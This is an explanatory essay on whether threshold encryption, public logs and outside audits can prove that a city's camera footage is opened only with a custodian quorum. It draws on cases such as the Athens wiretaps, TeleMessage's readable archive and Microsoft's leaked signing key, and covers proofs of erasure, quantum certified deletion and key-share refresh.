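If the system wrongly reports a user's content, the user eventually finds out, even if the operator would prefer to keep the mistake quiet. This doesn't help a journalist whose number plate really is on the list, because that match is correct.

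Scheffler and colleagues describe their protocols as practical and efficient. For number plates, the simple version above would need little storage or computation. A list of a million plates takes up 32 megabytes at 32 bytes per entry, and an ordinary search can confirm that a value is missing. Matching images is harder because the system should also recognise slightly altered copies. In an earlier protocol by Kulshrestha and Mayer, comparing one image with a list of a million took about 27 seconds, and the protocol missed almost 17 per cent of slightly altered images.

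Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't fully settle whether people should trust the list or the software that uses it. The list needs the same logging and attestation as the detector's program, because otherwise the city could load an uncertified list into a few cameras.

### Authorised records and complete records

The proofs of Frankle and colleagues and of Fetzer and colleagues show that a court authorised every opening in the log. The city's promise also requires that every reading of a recording appear in the log. The log cannot establish this, because it contains no information about readings outside it.

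Transparent decryption comes closer to showing outsiders every opening, because honest custodians compute nothing without a log entry. The log therefore covers every reading that needs their help, but not one that bypasses them. The proof by Cheval and colleagues assumes there are no bypasses, since in their model the secret leaves its owner only in encrypted form and nobody can copy the decryption key. The camera network doesn't guarantee either condition, because the detector processes readable frames and five custodians could at some point have pooled their shares to reconstruct the key.

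Suppose the log lists 212 openings last year, each with a valid warrant and five correct partial results. Someone with a copy of the private key could still unlock other recordings without the custodians, and those openings would not appear in the log.

Someone with a copied recording, such as a clip kept from a lawful opening, doesn't even need a key.

| What happened | Openings in the log | Openings with a valid warrant | Recordings that somebody read |
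|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cheated | 212 | 212 | 212 |
| Someone used a copied key on 3,000 other recordings | 212 | 212 | 3,212 |
| A technician copied all the frames | 212 | 212 | Possibly all of them |

Outsiders can see only the two middle columns, which are the same in every row.

### Looking for missing entries

Outsiders can test whether the log is complete by comparing it with other evidence, for example the custodians' own devices, if these count the partial results they compute. With five custodians per opening, 212 logged openings should produce 1,060 partial results. A higher total could mean that custodians helped with unlogged openings or that some attempts failed. This test can't detect a copied key, because the person who has it doesn't use the custodians' devices.

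Court cases give outsiders an independent way to check the ledger. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that police and a company who work together can post nothing, or post a consistent set of false entries. They therefore want judges to check the ledger whenever data from the company is used as evidence. Defence lawyers would have a strong reason to check too. The city could make this easier by logging a hash of each opened clip, which a lawyer could compare with the original file.

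How much this check reveals depends on how many secretly read recordings end up in court. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of this, the probability that 100 secret readings produce at least one piece of unlogged evidence is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. For ten secret readings, it is under 10 per cent. These figures are optimistic, because people who know about the check can avoid it. An officer can watch a clip illegally, learn where a suspect hides stolen goods, and then find a lawful reason to search the place. Someone who uses the footage to follow an ex-partner never presents it in court.

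An auditor can also plant records on which nobody should ever act. Computer security teams call these honeytokens. For example, an actor could stand in a closed courtyard that only one camera overlooks and hold up a card with the login details of an online account that has no other use. If someone tries to use those details and the log doesn't show that the recording was opened, someone has probably read it without a quorum. The auditor should stage the scene in front of the camera, because the city might recognise a file inserted later. The city must not know where or when the scene takes place.

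Suppose the auditor plants 50 such scenes a year, and a secret reader tries one in ten of the logins they see. If the reader watches the whole archive, the chance of at least one login attempt is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 per cent. If the reader watches a random 1 per cent of the recordings, it is about 5 per cent. Planted records are therefore better at exposing someone who reads everything than someone who looks up a particular person now and then. They may also miss a reader who copies the whole archive and uses software to search it for faces, since that reader may never look at the card.

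A year without login attempts is therefore weak evidence that the log is complete, while a single attempt is much stronger evidence that the log is incomplete, unless the actor or the auditor leaked the login details. An attempt doesn't show whether the reader had a copied key, a copied recording or access to the camera itself.

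## Why does one readable copy or side channel defeat the whole scheme?

A threshold gate controls one way of reading the footage, but someone who wants to watch a recording can pick whichever way is easiest. The city's promise of five custodians is therefore true only if every way of reading a recording takes five. If *k*(*p*) is the smallest number of people who can read a recording by path *p*, then

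effective threshold = the minimum of *k*(*p*) over all paths

| Path to a recording | Fewest people who can use it |
|---|---|
| The custodians decrypt it | 5 |
| Holders of a split backup key rebuild the key | 5 |
| The detection server's administrator saves the frames before encryption | 1 |
| An officer replays a clip saved from a lawful opening | 1 |

The minimum here is 1, and closing only one of the two single-person paths would leave it at 1. The minimum can differ between recordings because a saved clip exposes only that clip, while a copy of the private key exposes the whole archive and everything the cameras record until the city changes the key.

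A single readable copy with a 5 per cent chance of exposure carries about 1,500 times the risk of a corrupt quorum of five of nine custodians. With both risks present, the chance that somebody reads the footage improperly is 5.003 per cent. Raising the threshold from five to seven would lower it only to 5.000 per cent, so changes to the custodian arrangements barely reduce the risk while the copy exists.

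A gate with a bypass gives no more protection than ordinary passwords, which don't require nine custodians. It still keeps out everyone who can't reach the bypass, so an archive that one administrator can read is safer than one that anybody can read, but the city promised stronger protection.

A side channel that leaks frames from the detector can do as much damage as a copy, because the attacker then needs no custodians. Timing differences that reveal one custodian's share do less damage, since the attacker still needs four other custodians.

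### The Athens wiretaps of 2004 and 2005

Around the 2004 Olympic Games, intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone Greece's network, including those of the prime minister and his wife, several ministers, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and a US embassy employee. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the case from parliamentary testimony and technical documents.

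Mobile phones encrypted calls on their way to the nearest base station, but the calls then crossed Vodafone's core network unencrypted. The intruders attacked the Ericsson switches in that network.

Ericsson's system for lawful wiretaps had two parts. The tapping function, inside the switch, copied a call and sent the copy to a police phone line. Staff used the management system, an optional extra, to enter each tap that a court had ordered. An upgrade in early 2003 put the tapping function on Vodafone's switches, but Vodafone had not bought the management system. *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a press report that activating the function would have cost an operator millions of dollars for hardware, software and passwords. Both companies said that Vodafone had not paid for this, so officially the network had no working wiretaps.

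In August 2004, the intruders installed software that operated the tapping function directly. Ericsson had designed the switches so that engineers could change programs without a restart, and the intruders used this to patch 29 of about 1,760 blocks of code. The switches then sent copies of the tapped calls to mobile phones that the intruders had registered.

Ericsson's design allowed a simple check for misuse. The management system listed the taps that staff had requested, and the switch listed the taps that were active. An active tap without a request was probably illegal.

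| Situation | Taps requested | Taps on the switch's official list | Phones actually tapped | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful wiretap | 1 | 1 | 1 | The lists match |
| An employee sets up a tap without a request | 0 | 1 | 1 | The lists differ |
| The Athens software, if Vodafone had owned the management system | 0 | 0 | About 100 | The lists match |

Vodafone could not make this comparison because it had no list of requests. Buying the management system would probably not have exposed the intruders either. Their software kept the tapped numbers in its own part of the switch's memory and left them off the official list, so an auditor would have compared two empty lists.

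The software also hid itself from the technicians. When they listed the switch's active blocks, those connected with wiretapping were left out. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that the software also falsified the checksums, short codes that technicians compare to detect changed programs. An intruder who typed a harmless command followed by six spaces could turn off both the log and the alarm that should have reported that the log was off.

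On 24 January 2005, the intruders made a mistake while updating their software, and text messages from another operator went undelivered. This triggered an automatic failure report, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the fault. Ericsson's investigators looked at the dumps, snapshots of all the programs and data that each switch saved at regular intervals. They found two areas filled with phone numbers, and then the program that used them, which they reconstructed as about 6,500 lines of code. Ericsson warned Vodafone on 4 March.

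The investigators succeeded because they examined a copy of the memory with their own tools, while Vodafone's technicians had relied on the compromised switch's own reports. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend keeping logs and dumps on a separate computer with its own software, so that an intruder in the switch can't alter them. An auditor of the city's detector could also copy its memory to a separate computer, but the copy would contain readable frames. The auditor would have to feed the detector staged footage first, so that the audit doesn't create a readable copy of real footage.

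Much of the evidence soon disappeared. Vodafone removed the software at once, before police could locate the phones that received the calls. An upgrade then erased access logs, and staff destroyed the visitors' books after the usual six months. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million. By 2007, investigators had not identified the intruders or found any recordings, and they could not say whether any existed.

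The city should therefore tell auditors about every function that can copy footage, including functions it has never bought or switched on. Even if a maintenance feature requires a licence, someone who can change the program can use it to get the footage without one.

### TeleMessage's archive server

The wiretaps in Athens were the work of intruders. In the TeleMessage case, the readable copies were part of the product.

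TeleMessage sold modified versions of Signal, WhatsApp, Telegram and WeChat to companies and government agencies that have to keep records of their messages. It advertised "End-to-End encryption from the mobile phone through to the corporate archive", which would mean that TeleMessage itself could not read the messages. According to 404 Media's *Signal Clone TeleMessage Deleted Video About How It Works*, the company also claimed in a video that its version of Signal kept Signal's encryption intact. Messages were encrypted as they travelled between phones, but the app copied them after decrypting them.

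The product became widely known on 1 May 2025, when a news photograph showed the US national security adviser, Mike Waltz, using it. Within a week, two independent kinds of evidence had disproved the company's claim.

TeleMessage had published code for its Signal app on its website. Lee (2025), in *Despite misleading marketing, Israeli company TeleMessage, used by Trump officials, can access*, traced how the Android version handled a message. The app copied each message into a separate database and marked it as waiting for delivery. A background service then sent the waiting messages to TeleMessage's archive server, which forwarded them to the customer's archive. Lee concluded that the server received the messages in readable form.

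Lee had read the code but not run it, and could not tell from it what the server did with the messages. The published iPhone code appeared to be unmodified Signal, so a reviewer who had read only that version would have found no archiving.

A hacker who stole data from TeleMessage said that breaking into its systems took 15 to 20 minutes (Lee and Cox, 2025, *The Signal Clone the Trump Admin Uses Was Hacked*). The hacker used a web address on the archive server that sent a dump of the server's memory, about 150 megabytes, to anyone who opened it (Lee, 2025, *How the knock-off Signal app used by Trump officials got hacked*).

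The dumps contained readable messages from Signal, Telegram and WhatsApp, along with usernames, passwords and private keys. The reporters phoned some of the numbers in the data, and one person who answered confirmed the name and employer listed there. Lee (2025) reports in *DDoSecrets publishes 410 GB of heap dumps, hacked from TeleMessage's archive server* that a leak-publishing group later gave journalists and researchers access to thousands of dumps, all taken on 4 May.

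The two kinds of evidence make up for each other's weaknesses. The code describes what happens to every message, but only if the phones run it. The dumps come from the real server, though they contain only what was in its memory at certain moments. Together they leave little doubt that the server held readable copies. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47729* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government list of security flaws, records the same finding and notes that it contradicts TeleMessage's documentation. The US cybersecurity agency CISA calls this "hidden functionality" in an entry reproduced by GCVE (2025).

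Copying the users' keys would have had the same effect. 404 Media's *A Secure Chat App's Encryption Is So Bad It Is Meaningless* reports that TeleGuard, another messenger advertised as end-to-end encrypted, uploads its users' private keys to a company server. The company could therefore decrypt their messages.

The case shows why the city can't rely on evidence that covers only the quorum lock. Suppose TeleMessage's customers had locked their own archives with a five-of-nine key. Even if the key ceremony and the log of openings had been perfect, the hacker would still have read the messages on the server they passed through before reaching the archive.

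### Copies that nobody meant to make

Lee and Cox write that the TeleMessage data had been captured for debugging. Software often makes such copies without anyone deciding that they should exist.

| Source of the leak | How it arises | What it could reveal in the city's system |
|---|---|---|
| Crash file | The computer saves a program's memory when the program fails | Frames and interval keys that the detector was using |
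| Debugging log | A developer records intermediate results to find a fault | Number plates, faces or still images |
| Backup | A nightly copy includes temporary files | Frames that the server has since deleted |
| Search index | The system stores a description of each clip to make searches fast | Where each car was, and when |
| Metadata | Labels and file sizes stay readable | When a street was busy, since compressed video takes up more space when more is moving |

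Only some of these are plaintext copies, but a readable index of number plates can show when a journalist's car left home, even without the video. Some of the WhatsApp messages on TeleMessage's server were encrypted, but Lee could still read the sender's and recipient's names and phone numbers and the time of each message.

Restarting a device may not remove a secret from its memory either. *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (2018) considers a small device that restarts while it is using a secret key. The key can remain in memory unless the hardware erases the whole memory before any program starts.

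### The Microsoft key and its changing explanation

A company may be unable to find out how a secret leaked, even if it can search all its own systems. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel, describes how hackers linked to China broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and should have retired in 2021, and they used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a second flaw made the forged tokens work for government and business accounts too.

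In September 2023, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) gave a detailed explanation:

1. A signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a crash file.
2. The file should not have included the key, but a software fault let it in.
3. Staff who believed that the file contained no keys moved it from an isolated network to one connected to the internet.
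4. A program that searches for stray keys missed it.
5. The hackers took over the account of an engineer who had access to the file.

Microsoft called this the most probable explanation and said it no longer had logs that could confirm the theft. In March 2024, it added a correction to the same page, saying it had not found a crash file containing the key. It still thought that staff errors had let the key out of the secure environment and that the hackers had reached it through the engineer's account. People continue to cite the story as an example of a key leaking through a crash file.

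According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft realised soon after publication that the September account was inaccurate. It told the board in November but corrected the page only after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key while it was being created. The board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the hackers got the key.

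The theft was discovered because the hackers had to use Microsoft's servers to read the mail. The US State Department noticed unusual entries in a mailbox access log that was available only to customers with a more expensive licence. Someone who decrypted the city's footage at home with a copied key would leave no such entry.

### Why nobody can prove that no copy exists

Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare encryption to a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe without ever having had the key gives up any chance of reading its contents. But an encrypted file can be copied before it is returned or deleted, so the person who had it may still be able to read a copy once the key becomes available.

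The city could therefore show an inspector the same empty disks, complete logs and signed statements whether or not someone had kept a copy elsewhere.

Searching still helps. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a copy exists, and that a search would find an existing copy in 80 per cent of cases. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a copy falls to

(0.2 · 0.2) / (0.2 · 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.048

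or about 5 per cent. Searching the same servers again the next day would hardly lower it further, because a copy that the inspector missed is probably somewhere else. The city can do more by reducing the number of places where a copy could arise.

### Reducing the places where a copy could be

Encrypting inside the sensor keeps readable frames off the network and the servers. The detector needs readable frames, so it would have to move into the camera too, and the city would need more powerful cameras. The frames would still be readable inside each camera, and outsiders would have to check hundreds of devices on lamp posts instead of one server.

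The university could run a gateway that blocks all camera connections except those to the storage and key servers. This would stop a camera from sending a second video stream to a contractor.

The gateway can't read the encrypted traffic, though, and a rigged camera can leak the key without sending anything extra. In the earlier ElGamal example, the camera picked the random number 2, locked the interval key 8 and sent the pair (4, 12). Suppose the manufacturer programmed the camera to take its "random" numbers from a secret list. Anyone with the list knows that the number was 2 and can calculate the mask from the public key, 6² = 13 modulo 23. Dividing 12 by 13 modulo 23 gives the interval key, 8. A normal camera that picked 2 would send the same pair, so neither the gateway nor the custodians would notice. Reviewers would have to examine how the camera generates its random numbers.

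If each custodian's non-exportable key share stays inside an attested HSM or enclave, outsiders have to worry less about copies on laptops and memory sticks. This holds only if nobody has arranged a backup key and the hardware withstands attacks such as those on its connection to memory. The attestation also doesn't cover the footage itself.

Proofs of erasure let an outsider check that a device has overwritten its memory. The basic idea dates from 2010. A verifier sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold. If the device stores all of it, it has no room left for anything else.

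To test this, the verifier requests randomly chosen pieces of the data. A device that has secretly kept old data in 10 per cent of its memory is missing 10 per cent of the random data, so it has a 0.9 probability of answering each request correctly. The probability that it answers 71 requests correctly is 0.9⁷¹, or about 0.06 per cent. If the device has kept old data in only 1 per cent of its memory, the verifier needs more than 700 requests to detect it as reliably.

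The device could cheat by storing the random data on another computer and fetching each piece when needed. Earlier protocols therefore required the verifier to isolate the device, for example in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, replaced isolation with a time limit. The verifier measures how long each answer takes, and a device that has to consult a distant computer answers too late. They proved three such protocols secure. In two of them, the verifier sends only a short starting value, from which the device calculates the data that fills its memory.

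*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reports the first practical comparison, which tested seven protocols on three small devices. With the best settings, erasing 2 to 8 kilobytes and checking the result took between 1.3 and 31 seconds. The fastest protocol guarantees erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. The protocols of Bursuc and colleagues guaranteed erasure of 90 per cent in these tests, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error.

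A camera has far more memory than these devices. The original 2010 protocol took about 23 seconds for 8 kilobytes over Bluetooth on one device. At that rate, a gigabyte would take 35 days, so the city would need a much faster connection or a protocol that sends less data.

A proof of erasure also covers only the memory the verifier knows about. A hidden memory chip inside the camera would be close enough to answer in time. Bursuc and colleagues designed their protocols to remove malicious software, and say the protocols don't protect against forensic methods that can recover overwritten data. Erasing a camera doesn't affect frames it has already sent elsewhere.

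### Certified deletion with quantum states

Quantum physics allows an exception to the rule that nobody can prove deletion, because an unknown quantum state can't in general be copied. Broadbent and Islam used this to design an encryption scheme in which a server can prove that it has given up the encrypted data.

The scheme stores each bit in a quantum particle, such as a photon, in one of two ways, called upright and diagonal. Measuring the particle in the way the bit was stored gives the correct bit, while measuring it in the other way gives a random bit and destroys the original.

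Suppose a camera wants to store the single bit 1 on a server. It prepares four photons:

| Photon | Preparation | Bit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upright | 1 | Hides the message |
| 2 | Diagonal | 0 | Checks the deletion |
| 3 | Upright | 0 | Hides the message |
| 4 | Diagonal | 1 | Checks the deletion |

The upright bits add up to 1. The camera adds this to the message and keeps the remainder after division by 2, so 1 + 1 becomes 0. It sends the server the 0 and the photons, but keeps secret which photons are upright. (The real scheme adds another random mask, so that the server learns nothing about the message before it gets the key.)

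**Reading.** Someone with the key knows that photons 1 and 3 are upright, measures them, gets 1 and 0, and recovers the message.

To delete the message, the server measures all four photons in the diagonal way and sends back the results. The camera can check that the results for photons 2 and 4 are 0 and 1, as required. The measurement has destroyed the bits in photons 1 and 3, so the server can't recover the message even if it gets the key later.

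A server that measured every photon upright to keep the message would have to guess the bits of photons 2 and 4, so it would pass the check one time in four. With 100 photons to guess, its chance would be practically zero. Broadbent and Islam proved that the full scheme also withstands cleverer strategies. The key must stay secret until the server has sent its results, because someone with the key could read the message and still produce a valid proof of deletion.

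The original scheme was far from what a camera network needs. *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (2026) points out that each message requires a new secret key at least as long as the message. Only the sender could check the deletion. Later work removed several of these limits:

- *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extended the method to public-key encryption, which the cameras use.
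- Kalai and Raizes (2026), in *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, let anyone check the deletion, and the person who uploads the data needs only an ordinary computer and connection.
- *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) reduces the overhead, so that the encrypted data grows only in proportion to the message, and can also make the proofs publicly checkable.

Kalai and Raizes also describe a "Proof of No Intrusion", which checks, without destroying the encrypted data, whether the server has leaked it to somebody else. No such check is possible for an ordinary file.

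Broadbent and Islam's scheme needs only simple equipment to prepare and measure the particles, but an archive would also have to preserve the particles for weeks or months. The city could reduce quantum storage by protecting only the short interval keys this way and storing the video as ordinary encrypted files. If the server then proved that it had deleted an interval key, copies of that interval's encrypted video would be useless, even to someone who later obtained the custodians' private key.

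Certified deletion would not help with the frames in the detector's memory or a clip on an investigator's laptop. They are ordinary data, and anyone who can read them can copy them.

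## What would a full outside audit involve, and how long would it stay valid?

A full audit tests each of the five claims behind the city's promise. Anyone can do part of this work from home, but a search for bypasses needs inspectors who can enter buildings and open equipment.

Suppose a city has a network of 800 cameras. Before the audit, the city publishes an inventory of every camera, server, program, key and backup, and names everyone with administrator access. It also states which data can be accessed only with a quorum. The auditors can then report anything that isn't in the inventory, and the city has to explain it. The city pays for the audit, but the auditors are chosen by a body that the city's critics accept, and the city can't edit their report.

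| Claim | Evidence to demand | Who can check it | What would refute it | What outsiders still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever held the whole key | The DKG transcript, the film of the key ceremony, and each custodian's confirmation of its own messages | Anyone with a laptop | An invalid proof, a custodian who disowns a message, or a backup of the private key | No device leaked its share, and no quorum has pooled its shares since |
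| The custodians are independent | Contracts, invoices, lists of administrators, and a drill without the city's equipment | Journalists for public records, auditors for private ones | One employer, account or program that covers five custodians | The custodians have no private agreement |
| The running system is the one that reviewers examined | Source code, reproducible builds, a witnessed log, and attestation from servers and cameras | Programmers remotely, inspectors for the machines themselves | A running program that is missing from the log, or a device attached to a server's memory | The chip makers, the machines' host and the reviewers' skill |
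| The system records every opening | The log, the warrants, the counters in custodians' devices, and planted records | Anyone for the public entries, a court or auditor for sealed warrants | Footage in a trial without a matching log entry | Nobody reads footage without the custodians |
| No readable copy exists outside the gate | The inventory, network plans, storage purchases, and access to cabinets and staff | Inspectors on site | One saved frame, an unlisted recorder, or a second key in a camera | Every place the inspectors did not search |

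### What anyone can check from home

A member of the public can verify the key generation messages, compare the public key with the fingerprint in the film, rebuild the detector from its source code, and count the openings in the log. Once the data is public, people can do all of this every day without the city's permission.

These checks show little about who can read the footage, and they don't detect a second key in a camera. Benaloh and colleagues describe the same imbalance in elections, where independent parties can verify a published result repeatedly, but the secrecy of the votes depends on a closed group of trustees doing their job.

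Remote checks also rely on the city's list of devices. An outsider can request attestation reports from all 800 listed cameras without learning that an unlisted one exists.

### What needs inspectors on site

Inspectors need the right to arrive unannounced, open any cabinet, trace any cable and question any employee. If they announced their visit a week ahead, someone could remove a hidden recorder and put it back afterwards.

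Auditors check that the cable from a camera's sensor leads only to the chip that encrypts the video, and that the public key in the camera's memory matches the custodians' key. In the server room, they look for equipment between the processor and the memory, because attestation does not reliably reveal it. They also match serial numbers against the inventory and search for backup tapes, maintenance laptops and spare keys.

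Opening all 800 cameras would take a long time. Inspectors who open 250 at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one rigged camera if eight are rigged, but only a 31 per cent chance if just one is. One camera is enough to watch a newspaper's entrance, so the city's critics should choose some of the cameras that the inspectors open.

Purchase records can reveal large copies. If each camera produces 4 megabits per second and the city keeps 30 days of video, the archive needs about 1,040 terabytes. An auditor who finds invoices for twice that amount should ask what the rest is for. But the records can miss small copies, because a month of video from one camera takes up only 1.3 terabytes and fits on a portable disk.

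Staff may know about copies that no document mentions. Inspectors should interview them separately, without their managers present, and protect them from dismissal. Inspectors should also ask the administrators what happens if all nine custodians are unreachable.

### How a system that passed can change

| Change | How it can undo the result | How outsiders might notice | What to check again |
|---|---|---|---|
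| Software update | The new release saves frames | A new hash in the public log | The code, before the cameras accept it |
| New cameras outside the scheme | The police install cameras that send readable video | Purchase records, or a count of cameras in the street | The inventory and the wording of the promise |
| Replaced public key | Cameras encrypt for somebody else | A different fingerprint, or an opening that fails | The key in every camera |
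| Secret legal order | A supplier has to add access and keep quiet about it | Possibly not at all | Everything the order could cover |
| New custodians | Five now depend on one employer, or five former custodians have kept their shares | Published names and contracts | Independence, and the need for a new key |

The film of a key ceremony remains evidence of what happened that day, however old it is. A check of the detector's hash is useful until the next release, and a search for readable copies can be out of date the same day.

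Suppose the audit leaves a 5 per cent chance that it missed a bypass, and each month there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody secretly creates a new one. The chance that the system has had no bypass is then 95 per cent on the day of the audit, 75 per cent after a year (0.95 · 0.98¹²) and 46 per cent after three years. The city should therefore repeat the surprise inspections at least once a year, and check again immediately after any change that outsiders can see.

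### Secret orders

A British case shows how long a government can refuse to confirm an order that affects a system's security. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company such an order, called a "technical capability notice". Apple brought a claim in early 2025, according to Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges of the tribunal that hears such disputes. The tribunal refused the government's request to keep the claim's existence secret and leave any hearing off the court's published list.

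On 19 November 2026, the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the notice required Apple to remain able to access the contents of iCloud accounts. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature removes that ability by storing the keys only on users' devices, and Apple withdrew the feature for British users in February 2025. Officials refused to confirm or deny the notice for almost two years. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and parts of its reasoning remain secret.

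People in Britain learned of the change because the press reported the order and Apple removed the feature openly. According to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*, Apple says it has never built a backdoor or master key and never will. Another company might add a second key without telling anyone.

In the city, the public log would help if an order required new software, because the release would need an entry even if nobody could explain it. If the order instead required a technician to copy frames from a camera, the log would not help. Inspectors could question the technician, but the law might forbid an honest answer.

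Auditors should therefore find out which governments can give secret orders to the suppliers, the server's host and the custodians. A supplier may be subject to orders from governments other than its own. TechRadar's *Digital rights advocates urge EU to step in and save encryption* reports that privacy groups warned in September 2026 that Canada's Bill C-22 would let a minister secretly order European companies to weaken their products.

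### Refreshing the shares

Custodians can replace all their shares while keeping the same private key. In the two-of-three example, where shares are numbers modulo 11, the custodians hold the shares 2, 6 and 10. These lie on the line 9 + 4*x*, and the private key is 9.

1. Each custodian picks a random line that passes through zero at *x* = 0. Suppose they pick 3*x*, 5*x* and 2*x*.
2. Each sends every colleague the height of its line at that colleague's number.
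3. Each custodian adds the heights meant for it, including its own, to its old share.
4. Each checks the result and erases the old share.

| | Old share | From 3*x* | From 5*x* | From 2*x* | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Custodian 2 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Custodian 3 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

The new shares lie on the line 9 + 3*x*. Custodians 1 and 2 can still recover the private key, because 2·1 − 4 = −2, which is 9 modulo 11. The refresh can't change the key because every line it adds is zero at *x* = 0.

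The custodians publish commitments to their slopes, as in key generation, so that everyone can check the messages. Custodian 1 publishes 2³ = 8. Custodian 2 received 6 from custodian 1 and confirms that 2⁶ and 8² are both 18 modulo 23.

A refresh stops a thief who collects shares slowly. If the thief steals custodian 1's share before the refresh and custodian 2's after it, combining them gives 2·2 − 4 = 0, which is not the key. In a five-of-nine gate, the thief has to steal five shares between one refresh and the next. A thief who controls a custodian's computer during the refresh gets both the old share and the new one.

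### Handing over to new custodians

When the custodians change, a quorum of the old ones can split their shares among the new ones, which is called resharing. Suppose custodians 1 and 2, whose shares are now 1 and 4, hand over to three new people.

1. Custodian 1 picks a random line that starts at its share, 1 + 6*x*, and sends the newcomers 7, 2 and 8.
2. Custodian 2 does the same with 4 + 3*x* and sends them 7, 10 and 2.
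3. Each newcomer combines its two numbers with the usual weights, 2 and −1. The first gets 2·7 − 7 = 7, the second 2·2 − 10 = 5, and the third 2·8 − 2 = 3, all modulo 11.

The numbers 7, 5 and 3 lie on the line 9 + 9*x*, so any two newcomers can use the private key without anyone having computed it. Outsiders can check that the old custodians split their real shares, because 2 to the power of each share is already public. The group can also change the threshold. To require seven of nine custodians, for example, the old custodians would use curves with seven coefficients instead of lines.

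### Why a former quorum stays dangerous

Suppose custodians 1 and 2 hand over as planned but keep copies of their old shares, 1 and 4. They can still calculate the private key, 2·1 − 4 = 9 (mod 11). This lets them open the existing archive and any new recordings, because the cameras still use the same public key. Raising the threshold for the new custodians to seven would not stop them.

Every refresh or handover leaves behind another set of shares, and any five people who kept theirs from the same period could together open everything. If each retired custodian independently has a 20 per cent chance of having kept a share and being willing to sell it, the chance that a former set of nine contains a corrupt quorum is 2 per cent. After ten complete handovers, each to nine new people, the chance that at least one former set contains a corrupt quorum is 18 per cent.

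Attested erasure reduces this risk if the shares were in HSMs or enclaves. The city needs a new key when:

- five custodians from the same period have left and can't show that their shares are gone
- somebody may have copied the private key or a quorum of shares
- the city raises the threshold because it no longer trusts the old one.

The custodians then run the DKG again, and inspectors compare the new public key with the one in the cameras. The custodians have to keep the old shares until the footage encrypted under the old key expires. A city that changes its key every month, as suggested for the enclaves, would rarely need resharing.

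### Should anyone build such systems?

Most of the argument concerns "exceptional access", building a way for the authorities to read encrypted messages or phones. A messaging company that can't read its users' messages would have to create access that doesn't exist today, so a faulty gate would make users less safe. A camera operator can normally see everything already, so a faulty gate leaves the footage about as exposed as it was. It could still do harm if the protection it promises persuades residents to accept cameras they would otherwise have refused.

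In *Keys Under Doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) argue that exceptional access makes systems too complex to secure. They report that the US National Security Agency tested telephone switches built to comply with wiretapping rules and found security problems in every one submitted. Testing is even harder when the access is used in secret. Mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time even in public designs, and one well-known protocol from 1978 had a flaw that nobody found for 17 years.

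Stored keys also attract attackers and corrupt insiders. Between 1996 and 2006, insiders at Telecom Italia apparently enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people, including judges and journalists. Security engineers would normally split such keys among several holders, but Abelson and colleagues think that is impractical because the police demand rapid access. If the city wants a clip within minutes at three in the morning, its custodians must keep their shares on devices that are always online.

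Coercion is also a problem, because countries that don't trust one another would all demand access. The cryptographer David Chaum tried to solve this in 2016 with PrivaTegrity, a messaging system in which nine server administrators in nine countries would all have to cooperate to identify a user and decrypt messages. He argued that this would rule out covert mass surveillance. Techdirt's *Pioneer In Internet Anonymity Hands FBI A Huge Gift In Building Dangerous* replied that an intelligence agency would only need to break into nine servers. Nobody had publicly audited the system, and the prototype ran entirely on Amazon's cloud.

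The prototype's hosting is weak evidence about a finished system in nine countries. The objection about nine servers is more serious, because an agency that can break into one well-defended server may be able to break into all of them. The low odds for nine independent custodians would then not apply.

**The designers.** Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, accept that someone can secretly steal an escrow key and use it without leaving a trace. Their aim is to make abuse detectable, so that the public can react and the operators can replace the keys. (Matthew Green and Josh Benaloh are also among the 15 authors of *Keys Under Doormats*, so the two camps overlap.)

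In their simpler design, police must activate a warrant by posting information on a public ledger. Each sender's app reads the ledger and attaches a second encrypted copy of the message. The police can read this copy only if a warrant covering the message was active when the sender encrypted it. Limits agreed in advance, such as a maximum number of targets, apply to every warrant.

This would not suit the city, because police usually ask for footage after a crime. For access to older data, Green and colleagues need a much more powerful tool, extractable witness encryption. It locks data so that only someone with a valid proof can open it, in this case a proof that the required information is on the ledger. They also show that any system with the same guarantees for older data would provide a form of this tool, so designers can't easily avoid it. The city's custodians can enforce a similar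 rule with ordinary encryption, but only if enough of them are honest.

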